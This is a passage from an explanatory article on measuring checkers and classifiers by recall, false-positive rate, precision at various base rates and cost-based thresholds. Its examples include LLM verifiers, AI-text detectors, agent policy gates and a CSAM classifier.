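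The last column shows Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. On matched pairs it is the same as the net score. J depends on the threshold as well as on ability. Under the same assumptions, it is highest when *c* is zero, where A would score 0.71 and B 0.72. A has the higher J now, 0.70 to 0.65, because its threshold is closer to that point. If both error rates matter equally, J is a fair description of how the checkers currently perform, but it is a poor guide to which would be better after their thresholds are adjusted.

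The conclusion that A and B are equally able depends on the two bell curves being equally wide. If the scores of clean items were only 0.6 times as spread out as those of faulty ones, A would catch 79% of faulty items at a false-positive rate of 5%, clearly more than B. An evaluator can't tell which case is true from one point per checker, but with several points can plot z(recall) against z(false-positive rate). If the scores are normal, the points form a straight line whose slope is the spread of the clean scores divided by the spread of the faulty ones, so equal spreads give a slope of 1.

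Cacioli ran this check on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using each model's confidence to separate its correct answers to factual questions from its wrong ones. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions, and mostly between 0.5 and 0.8. Small models answering trivia are quite different from checkers looking for faults, but the result is a good reason not to assume equal spreads without testing.

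Even a form of d′ that allows for unequal spreads can make two systems look more alike than the areas under their curves do. In one of Cacioli's comparisons, the base version of Llama 3 8B scored 1.45 on this form of d′ and the version trained to follow instructions scored 1.39, which suggests almost equal ability. The areas under their curves, which don't depend on any assumed shape, were 0.84 and 0.77, which suggests a larger difference.

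### When fewer false alarms mean leniency

A model's false-positive rate can fall because the model has become better at telling errors from correct work or because it flags less overall. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, tried to distinguish these two causes. They had three open models check solutions to mathematical problems, 465 of them correct and 929 with an error. In one condition, the conversation already contained an exchange in which the same model had checked and repaired a different solution. The request that followed was the same in every condition, character for character.

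The table shows each model's rates without and with the earlier exchange, and the values of d′ and *c* that follow from them.

| Model | Recall | False-positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 90.8% → 90.5% | 18.5% → 15.7% | 2.22 → 2.32 | −0.22 → −0.15 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 90.1% → 88.5% | 23.2% → 19.7% | 2.02 → 2.05 | −0.28 → −0.17 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 96.9% → 95.7% | 69.1% → 62.6% | 1.37 → 1.40 | −1.18 → −1.02 |

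False alarms fell by 2.8 to 6.5 percentage points and recall by 0.3 to 1.6. Both rates fell, as they would with a higher threshold. The researchers repeated the test with five wordings of the request, which gave 15 combinations of model and wording. The criterion rose in all 15, and in 13 the rise stayed statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The change in d′ was not significant in any combination.

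This is strong evidence that the threshold moved, but weaker evidence that ability stayed the same. d′ is the difference between two z values and *c* is half their sum, so the random error in d′ is twice as large and a change in d′ has to be twice as big to be detected. Estimated d′ rose in 13 of the 15 combinations, so the models may have become slightly better judges too. When the researchers let the two Qwen models reason before answering, *c* rose again and d′ hardly changed.

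An unrelated exchange of the same length had little effect on false alarms in two models and slightly increased them in the third, so a longer conversation does not explain the result. But the effect may not extend to all models. Mazaheri and Mazaheri had excluded two other models beforehand because instructions to be strict or lenient barely affected them, and one of these flagged more correct solutions after the audit exchange than after the unrelated one.

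Youden's J rose by 1.9 to 5.3 points for all three models in the table, because they had been flagging too readily and the shift brought them closer to the midpoint. The leniency also seems to have been useful, since one of the researchers examined 50 of Ministral's original false alarms and judged 41 simply wrong and most of the rest defensible but strict. The same shift would probably harm a model that already flagged too little, but it would look like an improvement to anyone who checked only the false-positive rate.

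### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

When systems do provide scores, evaluators can avoid assumptions about bell curves by giving every system the same false-positive rate and comparing recall. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) sets out the procedure for detectors of machine-written text:

1. Choose a target rate α, such as 5%.
2. Run the detector on *m* texts by human writers and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
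3. Let *k* be α × *m*, rounded down.
4. Flag a new text only if its score exceeds the one in position *m* − *k*.

With 1,000 human texts and a target of 5%, *k* is 50 and the threshold is the 950th score, so at most 50 of the human texts can score above it.

Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *RAID*, compared twelve detectors at a target false positive rate of 5%, using a benchmark with almost 15,000 human texts and millions of machine-written ones. They fixed this rate because wrongly labelling a person's writing as machine-made does serious harm. They also measured how often the detectors flagged human texts at thresholds a user might pick without calibration. The table shows some of the results, with recall measured on machine texts that nobody had altered to evade detection.

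| Detector | False-positive rate at threshold 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 0.95 | Recall at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLTR | 100% | 99.3% | 0.05% | 62.6% |
| LLMDet | 97.9% | 96.0% | 75.3% | 35.0% |
| FastDetectGPT | 47.3% | 23.2% | 1.70% | 73.6% |
| RoBERTa-Base (ChatGPT) | 21.6% | 15.8% | 10.4% | 44.8% |
| RADAR | 7.48% | 3.48% | 1.23% | 70.9% |
| Binoculars | 0.07% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 79.6% |

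GLTR and Binoculars score text on different scales, so comparing them at the same threshold is a poor way to judge their quality. At a threshold of 0.5, GLTR flagged nearly every human text and Binoculars flagged none. To reach a 5% false-positive rate, Binoculars needed a threshold of about 0.1, while GLTR needed one between about 0.7 and 0.9. At that rate, Binoculars' recall was 17 points higher than GLTR's, a large gap but much smaller than the gap in false positives at 0.5.

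Some systems can't be compared this way. For example, the commercial detector ZeroGPT could not get below a false-positive rate of 16.9%, so its recall of 65.5% was not measured under the same conditions as the other detectors'.

Privacy researchers use much lower targets for the false-positive rate. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. A false positive is a record that the attacker wrongly believes was there. Carlini, Chien and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) that evaluators should report recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less. They reason that an attack that reliably exposes a few people is a serious breach, while one that is slightly better than guessing about everyone is practically useless. Both attacks can have the same average accuracy. An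 attack that is always right about 0.1% of users and guesses at random about the rest is 50.05% accurate, as is one with a 50.05% chance of being right about each user.

Real attacks showed the same problem. On an image classifier, an older attack that looks for records on which the model makes very small errors had an accuracy of 59.4%, but its recall was 0.0% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Another attack had an accuracy of only 53.5% but a recall of 2.2% at the same false-positive rate. Ranking the two by accuracy would have put the older attack first, even though it was useless at that rate. Carlini and colleagues designed a new attack, LiRA, for low false-positive rates and reached a recall of 8.4%. Researchers still widely regard it as the best attack of its type at very low false-positive rates, according to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*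 (2026).

Measuring a very low false positive rate requires a large number of clean items. The test had 25,000 records from outside the training data, so a rate of 0.1% allowed 25 false positives. A rate of 0.001%, which Carlini and colleagues also report, allowed none in a single run. The backtest benchmark had 48 clean items, too few to measure either rate.

### The whole area or part of it

Many researchers summarise the ROC curve by the area under it. The area does not require a choice of threshold, uses every item in the test, and does not depend on how common faults are. It is a reasonable summary when nobody yet knows how a system will be used.

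The main objection is that most of the area comes from thresholds that nobody would use. Carlini and colleagues point out that false-positive rates above 50% are irrelevant to a practical attack, yet contribute more than half of the area. Gulati and Wunder make a similar point about reviewers who have time to check only some of a model's answers. They prove that

average recall = π/2 + (1 − π) × area

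where π is the share of answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of those wrong answers that reach the reviewer. The average runs over all possible review budgets, from checking nothing to checking everything. The area therefore gives a budget of 80% as much weight as one of 5%.

One study compared two ways of ranking a model's answers to math problems for review. One used the model's own probability that the answer was correct, and the other used a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity. For one model and problem set, the areas under the two curves were too close to establish a difference. But when a reviewer could check only 5% of the answers, the probe found 9.3 percentage points more of the errors. At that budget, the probe was ahead in all six combinations of model and problem set, by 1.3 to 22.5 points. However, it takes more work to set up, because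 its training requires answers already marked right or wrong.

The *partial area* under the ROC curve covers only the part of the curve up to some false-positive rate, such as 5%. Dividing it by that rate gives the average recall over the range. The partial area leaves out thresholds with too many false positives to be useful, and it doesn't depend on a single point that may be unrepresentative.

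The partial area still requires a choice of range, and that choice can decide the result. Checkers P and Q have the same total area. Up to a false-positive rate of 40%, average recall is 60% for P and 50% for Q, so P looks better. But at exactly 20%, Q catches all five faulty items and P catches three. Someone who knows the rate they will operate at should compare recall at that rate. The partial area is more suitable if they know only a range. Showing the curve lets readers with other needs make their own comparison.

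### Does a threshold still work on other texts?

A threshold that produces a 5% false-positive rate on one set of clean items may produce a very different rate on another. Dugan and colleagues had to set thresholds separately for each type of text. A RoBERTa detector trained on GPT-2 output needed a threshold of 0.032 on news articles and 0.998 on poems to reach a 5% false-positive rate. Using the news threshold on poetry would wrongly flag far more than 5% of human-written poems.

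*Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (Ozaman, 2026) studied the detection of machine-written text in Kazakh, using human texts published before ChatGPT existed. One detector, which Ozaman had trained on Kazakh, ranked texts almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of 0.998. But at its default threshold of 0.5, it flagged 7.6% of human passages, and 24.4% when they were cut to their first 50 words. The machine texts in its training data were shorter than the human ones, so it probably learned to treat shortness as a sign of machine writing.

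Ozaman then set a new threshold, aiming for a false-positive rate of 1% on 391 human-written passages about topics the detector had not seen. On the test passages, the false-positive rate fell from 7.6% to 0.8%. Recall stayed at 98.8% for text from the models whose output the detector had trained on, but fell from 94.8% to 83.5% for text from other models. On 50-word excerpts, the new threshold cut the false-positive rate to 1.0% and recall from 99.5% to 67.5%.

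The new threshold is uncertain because, with 391 passages and a target of 1%, it depends on the three or four highest-scoring passages. Ozaman calculates that the true rate of false accusations at a threshold set this way would usually lie between 0.4% and 2.6%. A school promised 1% could therefore see more than twice as many false accusations as it expected.

Recalibration helps only if the detector ranks texts well. Five public detectors trained on English ranked Kazakh texts poorly, and one flagged 81.4% of the human passages. With thresholds reset to a 1% false positive rate, none caught more than 1.3% of the machine texts. Changes to the texts can also make a detector's ranking worse. When texts were converted from Cyrillic to the planned Latin alphabet, the area under the ROC curve for Ozaman's own detector dropped from 0.998 to 0.384, which is worse than chance. Converting them back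 to Cyrillic restored its recall without a change to the threshold.

Only 33 of the 52 human passages that Ozaman checked were sound. The others included broken text and passages that read like machine translation. The measured rates therefore apply to Kazakh text as it appears online and may differ for students' essays.

Even within one type of text, an average can hide differences between writers. *Who Writes What* (Li and Wan, 2025) applied the 5% rule to detectors and tested them on essays by 2,569 people, mostly learners of English in Asia, and on machine-written counterparts. Accuracy varied with the writers' proficiency and with whether English was their native, second or foreign language. Because these accuracy figures combine human and machine texts, they don't show how much more often the detectors wrongly flagged one group's writing than another's. That would require a separate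 false-positive rate for each group.

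## What does a false-positive rate mean once a system is in use?

A false-positive rate is the share of clean items that a system wrongly flags. Someone who acts on the flags doesn't know which items are clean, so they need to know the precision, which is the share of flags that are right. Precision depends on the base rate, the share of all items that are faulty. A benchmark with equal numbers of faulty and clean items has a base rate of 50%, and few real settings come close to that.

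Suppose checkers A and B from the first section each review 10,000 items. A still has 90% recall and a 20% false-positive rate, and B still has 70% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. The table compares a setting where 1% of items are faulty with one where 30% are.

| | A, base rate 1% | B, base rate 1% | A, base rate 30% | B, base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty items | 100 | 100 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
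| Faulty items flagged | 90 | 70 | 2,700 | 2,100 |
| Clean items flagged | 1,980 | 495 | 1,400 | 350 |
| Precision | 4% | 12% | 66% | 86% |

At a base rate of 1%, A finds 20 more faults than B and makes 1,485 more false accusations, about 74 for each extra fault. At 30%, A finds 600 more faults and makes 1,050 more false accusations, or 1.75 for each extra fault, although neither checker has changed. An editor screening submissions for rare fraud would probably want B, while an engineer testing code from an unreliable source might well want A.

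With π as the base rate, the general formula is:

precision = π × recall / [π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate]

The same relation is easier to use in odds. The odds that a flag is right equal the odds that an item is faulty multiplied by the ratio of recall to the false-positive rate. That ratio is 4.5 for A and 14 for B. At a base rate of 1%, the odds that an item is faulty are 1 to 99, so the odds that a flag from B is right are 14 to 99, or about 1 to 7. Most of B's flags are therefore wrong, despite its high ratio, because faults are so rare.

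### Choosing an operating point by cost

Precision doesn't settle which checker to use, because a missed fault and a false accusation rarely do equal harm. Let *M* be the cost of a missed fault and *F* the cost of a false accusation. The expected cost per item is:

π × (1 − recall) × *M* + (1 − π) × false-positive rate × *F*

A user can also flag nothing or flag everything. Which of the four options is cheapest depends on the ratio of *M* to *F*:

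| Cheapest option | *M*/*F* at a base rate of 1% | *M*/*F* at a base rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | below 7 | below 0.17 |
| Checker B | 7 to 74 | 0.17 to 1.75 |
| Checker A | 74 to 792 | 1.75 to 18.7 |
| Flag everything | above 792 | above 18.7 |

Each boundary is the number of extra false accusations per extra fault caught when moving down one row. Someone who thinks a missed fault is as bad as ten false accusations should therefore use B in the first setting and A in the second. Someone who thinks the two errors are equally bad should use neither checker in the first setting, since B would do more harm than good.

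If a system gives each item a probability *p* of being faulty, the user can apply the same reasoning to one item at a time. Flagging the item has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and passing it has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Flagging is cheaper when:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed fault and a false accusation are equally bad, the threshold for flagging a fault is 50%. If a missed fault is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if a false accusation is nineteen times as bad, it is 95%. A default threshold of 50% therefore assumes that the two errors are equally bad, and the user may not agree. Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, warns against using that default without checking it. Decision models are classifiers that return a probability for each question instead of writing an answer.

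The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate for the items under review. Suppose a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of a fault, or odds of 9 to 1, on a test set where half of the items are faulty. Where only 1% of items are faulty, the prior odds are 99 times lower, so an item with the same score has odds of 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. A user with a 10% threshold should pass that item despite its score of 0.9. This correction assumes that faulty items look the same in both settings, that clean items do too, and that only the proportion of each differs.

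Medical researchers use a related measure, the *net benefit*, in a method called decision curve analysis. It credits a test with its true positives and subtracts its false positives at an exchange rate:

net benefit = TP/*N* − (FP/*N*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

Here *N* is the number of items and *t* is the threshold probability, the lowest chance of a fault at which the user would want to act. By the cost rule above, *t* / (1 − *t*) equals *F*/*M*. At a *t* of 10%, nine false positives cancel one true positive. At a base rate of 1%, B then scores 70 − 495/9, or 15 per 10,000 items, which is as good as finding 15 faults with no false positives. A scores 90 − 1,980/9, or −130, which is worse than using no checker and flagging nothing. At a base rate of 30%, A scores 2,544 and B scores 2,061. Flagging every item, which requires no checker, scores 2,222, so it would be better than using B.

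A decision curve plots net benefit against *t*, with flagging nothing and flagging everything drawn for comparison. Users who disagree about how harmful an error is can still agree on a system if its curve is highest across the range of *t* they consider reasonable. At a base rate of 1%, B beats A for every *t* above 1.3%, a range that includes almost anyone who would hesitate before making an accusation. At a base rate of 30%, the curves cross at 36%, so A is the better choice for users whose *t* is below that value and B for those above it.

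Written with rates, the formula is π × (recall − λ × false-positive rate), where the exchange rate λ is *t* / (1 − *t*) × (1 − π) / π. When *t* is 10%, λ is 11 if 1% of items are faulty and 0.26 if 30% are. The same opinion about harm can therefore give the false-positive rate very different weights, whereas Youden's J always gives it a weight of 1.

Both calculations count every error of one kind as equally harmful, which is often false in practice. A reviewer who can read 600 flags a week could read all 565 of B's in the first setting, but would leave most of A's 2,070 unread, including most of the correct ones.

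### How precise must a flag be to do any good?

Net benefit is positive only when precision is above *t*, so acting on flags breaks even when precision equals *t*. People usually choose *t* based on their opinions about harm. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) instead measured *t* for flags that tell a language model to doubt its own reasoning.

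Four open models solved mathematics problems step by step and stated their confidence after each step. Theron cut some solutions off after the first wrong step and others after a sound step, replaced the stated confidence with either 10% or 95%, and let the model continue. In one version, the prompt told the model to re-examine its work if its confidence was below 50%. A low figure after a wrong step made a correct final answer more likely, and a low figure after a sound step made it less likely. If a monitor flags steps with a given precision, the expected change in accuracy per flag is:

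precision × gain − (1 − precision) × loss

The change is zero when precision equals loss / (gain + loss). The table gives the results for the version with the instruction to re-examine. Gains and losses are in percentage points.

| Model | Gain after a wrong step | Loss after a sound step | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 35.0 | 9.1 | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.0 | 5.8 | 27.7% |
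| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 | 22.8 | 58.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.5 | 11.0 | 81.4% |

If one step in ten is wrong and checkers A and B are used as monitors, 33% of A's flags would be correct, compared with 61% of B's. A's flags would help Phi-4 and Qwen but harm the other two models, while B's would help every model except Mistral. False alarms harm Llama more than Qwen because Llama more readily abandons correct work. The right operating point therefore depends on both how common errors are and what happens after a flag.

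The thresholds are rough. Theron placed the flag at the first wrong step, which a real monitor would often miss by a step or more, and tested only problems that the model solved some of the time. Phi-4's loss was not statistically significant, so its figure of 20.5% is especially uncertain. Break-even precision is also only a test of whether flags help on average. A monitor whose flags were all correct would pass it for every model, but would be almost useless if it very rarely raised one.

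### When a test finds few false positives or none

These calculations treat recall and the false-positive rate as known, but an evaluator has only estimates of them. When faults are rare, a small error in the false-positive rate can greatly change precision.

Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and other harms. Language models wrote the 2,332 test messages. Many of the harmless ones, such as a real bank's fraud warning or a harmful message with only the harmful element removed, closely resembled harmful ones. In English, the service caught between 84.9% and 94.1% of harmful messages, depending on the category, and wrongly flagged between 0% and 4.3% of harmless ones.

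The table shows the precision that three of these results imply at lower base rates. The first figure in each cell is calculated from the measured rates. The figure in brackets is Tuzhykov's cautious estimate, which uses the lower end of the 95% interval for recall and the upper end of the interval for the false-positive rate.

| Category | Recall | False-positive rate (95% interval) | Precision at a base rate of 1% | At 5% | At 10% |
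|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 92.5% | 4.3% (1.8–9.6%) | 18% (8%) | 53% (32%) | 71% (50%) |
| Recruiting money mules | 94.1% | 1.7% (0.5–6.1%) | 36% (13%) | 74% (43%) | 86% (62%) |
| Romance scams | 85.5% | 0% (0–3.2%) | 100% (20%) | 100% (57%) | 100% (73%) |

Precision for social engineering was 95.7% on the balanced test set. On a platform where one message in a hundred is harmful, the same false-positive and false-negative rates would mean that more than four in five flags were wrong.

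The romance-scam detector flagged none of the harmless English messages, so its measured precision is 100% at any base rate. But there were fewer than 120 such messages. If the true false-positive rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no false positives in *n* independent trials is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest plausible rate, which is close to 3/*n*. With no false positives in 300 clean items, the true rate could still be about 1%. With 48 items, as in the backtest benchmark, it could be 6%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean items with no false positives. Tuzhykov's limit of 3.2% is a little higher than 3/*n* because it uses the Wilson interval, which is more conservative.

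The trials must also be independent. Three hundred essays by thirty students give less information than one essay each from three hundred students, because a detector that misreads one person's style will probably misread it again. Tuzhykov notes that the harmless near-copies came from specific harmful messages, so the intervals in the table may be too narrow.

Ordinary messages look less like scams than the test messages did, which would lower the false-positive rate in use. The recall estimate may be too high, because two model families wrote nearly all of the messages, and recall was only 68% on the 28 harmful ones from a third family. The vendor engaged the company that commissioned and funded the study, although Tuzhykov reports that the vendor had no editorial control. A platform can't get its own precision from any test set, and Tuzhykov advises platforms to measure false positives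 on a sample of their own traffic.

### False positives per rule, per action and per session

A false-positive rate of 1% can be tolerable or unacceptable, depending on what the system counts as an item. If it makes many judgments on the same piece of work, and one wrong flag is enough to cause trouble, the false-positive rate per piece of work will be much higher than the rate per judgment.

Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, measured both. A coding agent is an AI system that runs commands and edits files. Beno's company, Agent Approve, makes a tool that checks each action an agent takes against a list of rules, such as a ban on permanently deleting data, and can block the action or ask the user to approve it. The test applied 23 such rules to synthetic actions, of which 252 were clean, meaning they broke none of the rules.

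When each rule was a one-sentence definition, the decision model Jev 1.14 had a false-positive rate of 2.49% per rule, but at least one rule fired on 77 of the 252 clean actions (30.6%). Beno then added to each rule examples of what it did and did not cover. The rate per rule fell by two-thirds, to 0.83%, and the number of clean actions interrupted fell by more than five-sixths, to 12 (4.8%). Recall rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, so the longer rules were better on both metrics.

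An evaluator has to count interrupted actions directly, because the rate per action can't be worked out from the rate per rule. If the 23 rules made errors independently, a rate of 2.49% per rule would interrupt 1 − 0.9751<sup>23</sup>, or 44%, of clean actions, and a rate of 0.83% would interrupt 17%. Both figures are well above what Beno observed. False alarms tend to fall on the same actions, and an action that sets off four rules is interrupted only once. The rate per rule also includes wrong flags on actions that broke some other rule, where an interruption was justified anyway.

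The counts can change by different amounts for different models. On 60 clean actions from new scenarios, examples raised the model Clef Flash's per-rule false-positive rate only from 0.53% to 0.69%, but its interruptions rose from 3 to 7.

Applying many rules also helps, because a dangerous action often breaks several of them and one correct flag is enough to stop it. With the short definitions, the leading models missed 10% to 15% of individual violations but failed to flag only 2.6% to 7.3% of dangerous actions under any rule.

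A developer may care more about the number of false alarms in a working session than about the rate per action. In a session with 50 clean actions, an interruption rate of 30.6% means about 15 needless requests for approval, and a rate of 4.8% means two or three. Even at the lower rate, about nine sessions in ten would contain at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. People who receive many needless requests may start to approve everything, including the actions the tool correctly flags, and then its recall no longer protects them.

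The 252 actions came from a limited number of scenarios, so Beno's estimate of the improvement is less precise than their number might suggest. Beno resampled whole scenarios to calculate the uncertainty. The reduction was 25.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 13.2 to 40.8. The direction is clear, but the size could differ considerably in another set of projects.

False alarms also accumulate along a chain of reasoning. Theron considers a monitor that checks every step and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If the first error is in step six, the chance of reaching it without a false alarm is 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or 77%. Theron treats the remaining 23% as a further loss of sound solutions, which seems too pessimistic. In the experiment, false doubt lowered accuracy by at most 22.8 percentage points, because models often reached the right answer anyway. One false alarm in 23% of solutions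 would then lower accuracy by about five points, still a substantial loss from a monitor whose error rate per step looks small.

### Precision in live traffic

Once a system is in use, reviewers can measure its precision by checking how many of the flagged items are faulty. They can't measure its recall unless they also search the unflagged items for faulty ones that the system missed.

OpenAI (2026) published a model card, which describes a model's training and performance, for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. The card separates offline from online evaluation and includes a section on interpreting precision in the online results. Offline tests use images with known labels, so they can measure recall. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated from user-uploaded images that the new classifier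 would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones.

By that estimate, the new tool flags 52 images for every 100 that the old one flagged, with the same number of correct flags. Precision therefore rises by a factor of 100/52, or 1.9, which agrees with OpenAI's statement that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse. Many levels of precision are consistent with this ratio. False positives fell from 90 to 42 if 10 of the old tool's 100 flags were correct, and from 70 to 22 if 30 were.

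Comparing two tools' false positives at an equal number of catches reverses the method in *RAID*, which fixes the false-positive rate and compares recall. It suits live traffic because only images that at least one tool flagged need labels. Abusive images that both tools miss don't affect the comparison, so it can't show how many there are.

Companies that tried the classifier early reported results that look comparable but have different denominators. Newsroom America gives three:

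- At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. This is a precision at a strict threshold.
- At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. This is a share of flags too, but it depends on the company's policy for banning users as well as on whether the flag was right.
- SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations. This is a recall.

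None of the three would carry over to another platform unchanged. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that many platforms first compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. If that step removes the known images before the classifier runs, the base rate among the remaining images is lower, so the same classifier has lower precision.

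The classifier's recall also differed between racial groups. Rodriguez and colleagues report from the card that the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. If the test images resemble real ones, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. Without a false-positive rate for each group, it is hard to tell whether the classifier is worse at recognising abuse in these images or whether its threshold is in effect stricter for them. A separate threshold could close much of the gap if the threshold is the problem, but otherwise it would mostly replace missed abuse with false accusations.

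### Detectors of AI-written text

Teachers and editors who use a detector of AI-written text face all of these problems at once. They rarely know the base rate, a false accusation can damage someone's education or career, and the same people submit texts repeatedly.

Early detectors of AI-written text were inaccurate. The classifier in OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) caught 26% of AI-written texts in a difficult test set and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. At those rates, if one text in ten were AI-written, only 24% of the texts it flagged would be AI-written. OpenAI withdrew it within six months because of its low accuracy. Liang and colleagues reported in *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (2023) that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of essays by non-native writers. If one essay in ten were AI-written, a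 detector with that false-positive rate could catch every AI-written essay and still only 15% of the essays it flagged would be AI-written.

These figures are out of date, and it would be wrong to cite them as the error rates of current detectors. Ozaman's recalibrated detector, for example, wrongly flagged 0.8% of human passages in Kazakh. But a low rate does not remove the base-rate problem. Flags are less reliable when fewer essays are AI-written, so a teacher who expects little AI use should trust the detector less. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. In a class where 30% of the essays are AI-written, 97% of its flags are right. In a class where 2% are, 65% are right, and about one flagged student in three is innocent.

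The false-positive rate per student differs from the rate per essay. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of essays and its errors are independent, a student who writes 40 essays over a degree and never uses AI has a 33% chance of at least one false accusation. The errors probably aren't independent, since people tend to keep their style. At the other extreme, the detector might flag half of the essays by 2% of students and none by anyone else. Its false-positive rate would still be 1%, but each student in that 2% would face about 20 false accusations. A university that treated a second flag as confirmation of the first would seriously misjudge these students. To find out which case is closer to the truth, an evaluator needs several texts from each writer.

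The rate also depends on which labels count as accusations. Some detectors have a third label, "mixed", for texts they judge to be partly AI-written. Suppose a detector labels 2 of 1,000 human essays "AI" and 18 "mixed". Its false-positive rate is 0.2% if only the "AI" label counts and 2% if both do. The 0.2% figure is fair for a school that ignores "mixed", and the 2% figure for a school that calls in every student whose essay isn't labelled "human". Recall has to be calculated with the same rule. A developer who counted "mixed" as a catch on AI-written essays but not as a false positive on human ones would make the detector look better than it could perform in any school.

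Could a better detector do away with false accusations? There is a mathematical argument that it could not, as long as people write in varied ways and some of them write much as language models do. Suppose that a detector sees nothing but the text. Let *D* be the total variation distance between AI-written texts and texts by some group of people. *D* is 0 if the two kinds of text have exactly the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. For any detector:

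recall − false-positive rate for the group ≤ *D*

If *D* is 0.8 for a group, a detector that catches 90% of AI-written texts must wrongly flag at least 10% of the group's texts. If *D* is 0.99 for another group, a detector can achieve the same recall there without any false positives. A single threshold can therefore be harmless to most writers but very unfair to a few, and training cannot remove the limit that *D* sets.

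The inequality is certain, but how much it matters depends on *D*, which nobody can measure directly for real writers. A detector that performs badly on a group gives only a lower limit for *D*, so the seven detectors of 2023 don't show that non-native writing is inherently hard to tell from AI writing. A better detector might separate the two easily. *D* also changes with the task. It tends to rise with the length of the text, because a longer text contains more evidence, and it falls if students ask a model to imitate their style. The argument also allows for a detector with no false positives, if its recall is low enough.

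A school can also drop the argument's main assumption, that it judges only the text, by checking drafts and the document's editing history or by talking with the student about the essay. This evidence can distinguish between two students whose finished texts look equally machine-like. It helps most if the detector's flag only decides which essays get a closer look. The false-positive rate then measures the share of innocent students who have to explain their work, and the rate of false accusations depends on how well teachers judge the explanations.

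## Why not average the two numbers into one score?

Averaging recall with the share of clean items that a system correctly clears (its specificity) gives one number that anyone can rank by. But every weighted average fixes an exchange rate between the two metrics. If *w* is the weight on recall and *F* is the false-positive rate, then:

*w* × recall + (1 − *w*) × (1 − *F*) = (1 − *w*) + *w* × (recall − λ*F*), where λ = (1 − *w*) / *w*

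Since *w* is the same for every system, the average ranks systems in the same order as recall − λ*F*. The exchange rate λ is the amount of recall that offsets one unit of false-positive rate. Equal weights set it to 1, and a weight of 80% on recall sets it to 0.25. An evaluator who picks equal weights because they look neutral is still treating a one-point rise in the false-positive rate as exactly as bad as a one-point drop in recall.

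Ulesov and colleagues made the exchange rate explicit by scoring their backtest auditors with λ at 0.25, 1 and 2. The table shows the scores for code when the prompt warned that clean items were common.

| Model | Recall | False-positive rate | λ = 0.25 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 16.7% | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
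| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 87.5% | 0% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 79.2% | 0.80 | 0.21 | −0.58 |

DeepSeek dominates the other three on these two metrics, so it comes first at any λ. Second place depends on the weights. GPT-4.1 mini caught six faults that Gemini missed, but it made eight false accusations and Gemini made none. The two therefore tie when λ is 6/8, or 0.75, and GPT-4.1 mini scores higher when λ is lower than that. With 60% of the weight on recall, GPT-4.1 mini leads 0.933 to 0.925, but with 50%, Gemini leads 0.938 to 0.917. If Gemini had caught two more faults, the tie would have been at 0.5, so a test with 48 faulty items gives only a rough estimate of where it falls.

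As in the net-benefit formula, how bad λ makes a false accusation relative to a missed fault depends on the base rate. Half of the benchmark's items are faulty, so a λ of 0.75 makes a false accusation three-quarters as bad as a missed fault. Where one backtest in ten is faulty, the same λ makes it only one-twelfth as bad.

Adding a metric can remove a clear winner. Ulesov and colleagues also counted how often a model named the right kind of flaw, cited the right lines and proposed a relevant fix. GPT-4.1 mini did all of this for 97.9% of the faulty items and DeepSeek for 87.5%, so DeepSeek doesn't dominate on all three metrics. They recommend reporting each measure separately and argue that a single aggregate would have made all four models look close to perfect. That is true only if the aggregate gives false accusations little weight, since GPT-4o mini scores 0.21 when λ is 1.

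### What different means reward

Balanced accuracy is the arithmetic mean of recall and specificity. It always has a λ of 1 and equals (1 + *J*) / 2, where *J* is Youden's J. Ordinary accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is also a weighted average of the two, but its weights depend on the base rate π, so λ is (1 − π) / π. If 1% of items are faulty, λ is 99, and a checker that never flags anything is 99% accurate.

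Some evaluators prefer the geometric mean (the square root of the product of the two shares) or the harmonic mean (twice their product divided by their sum).

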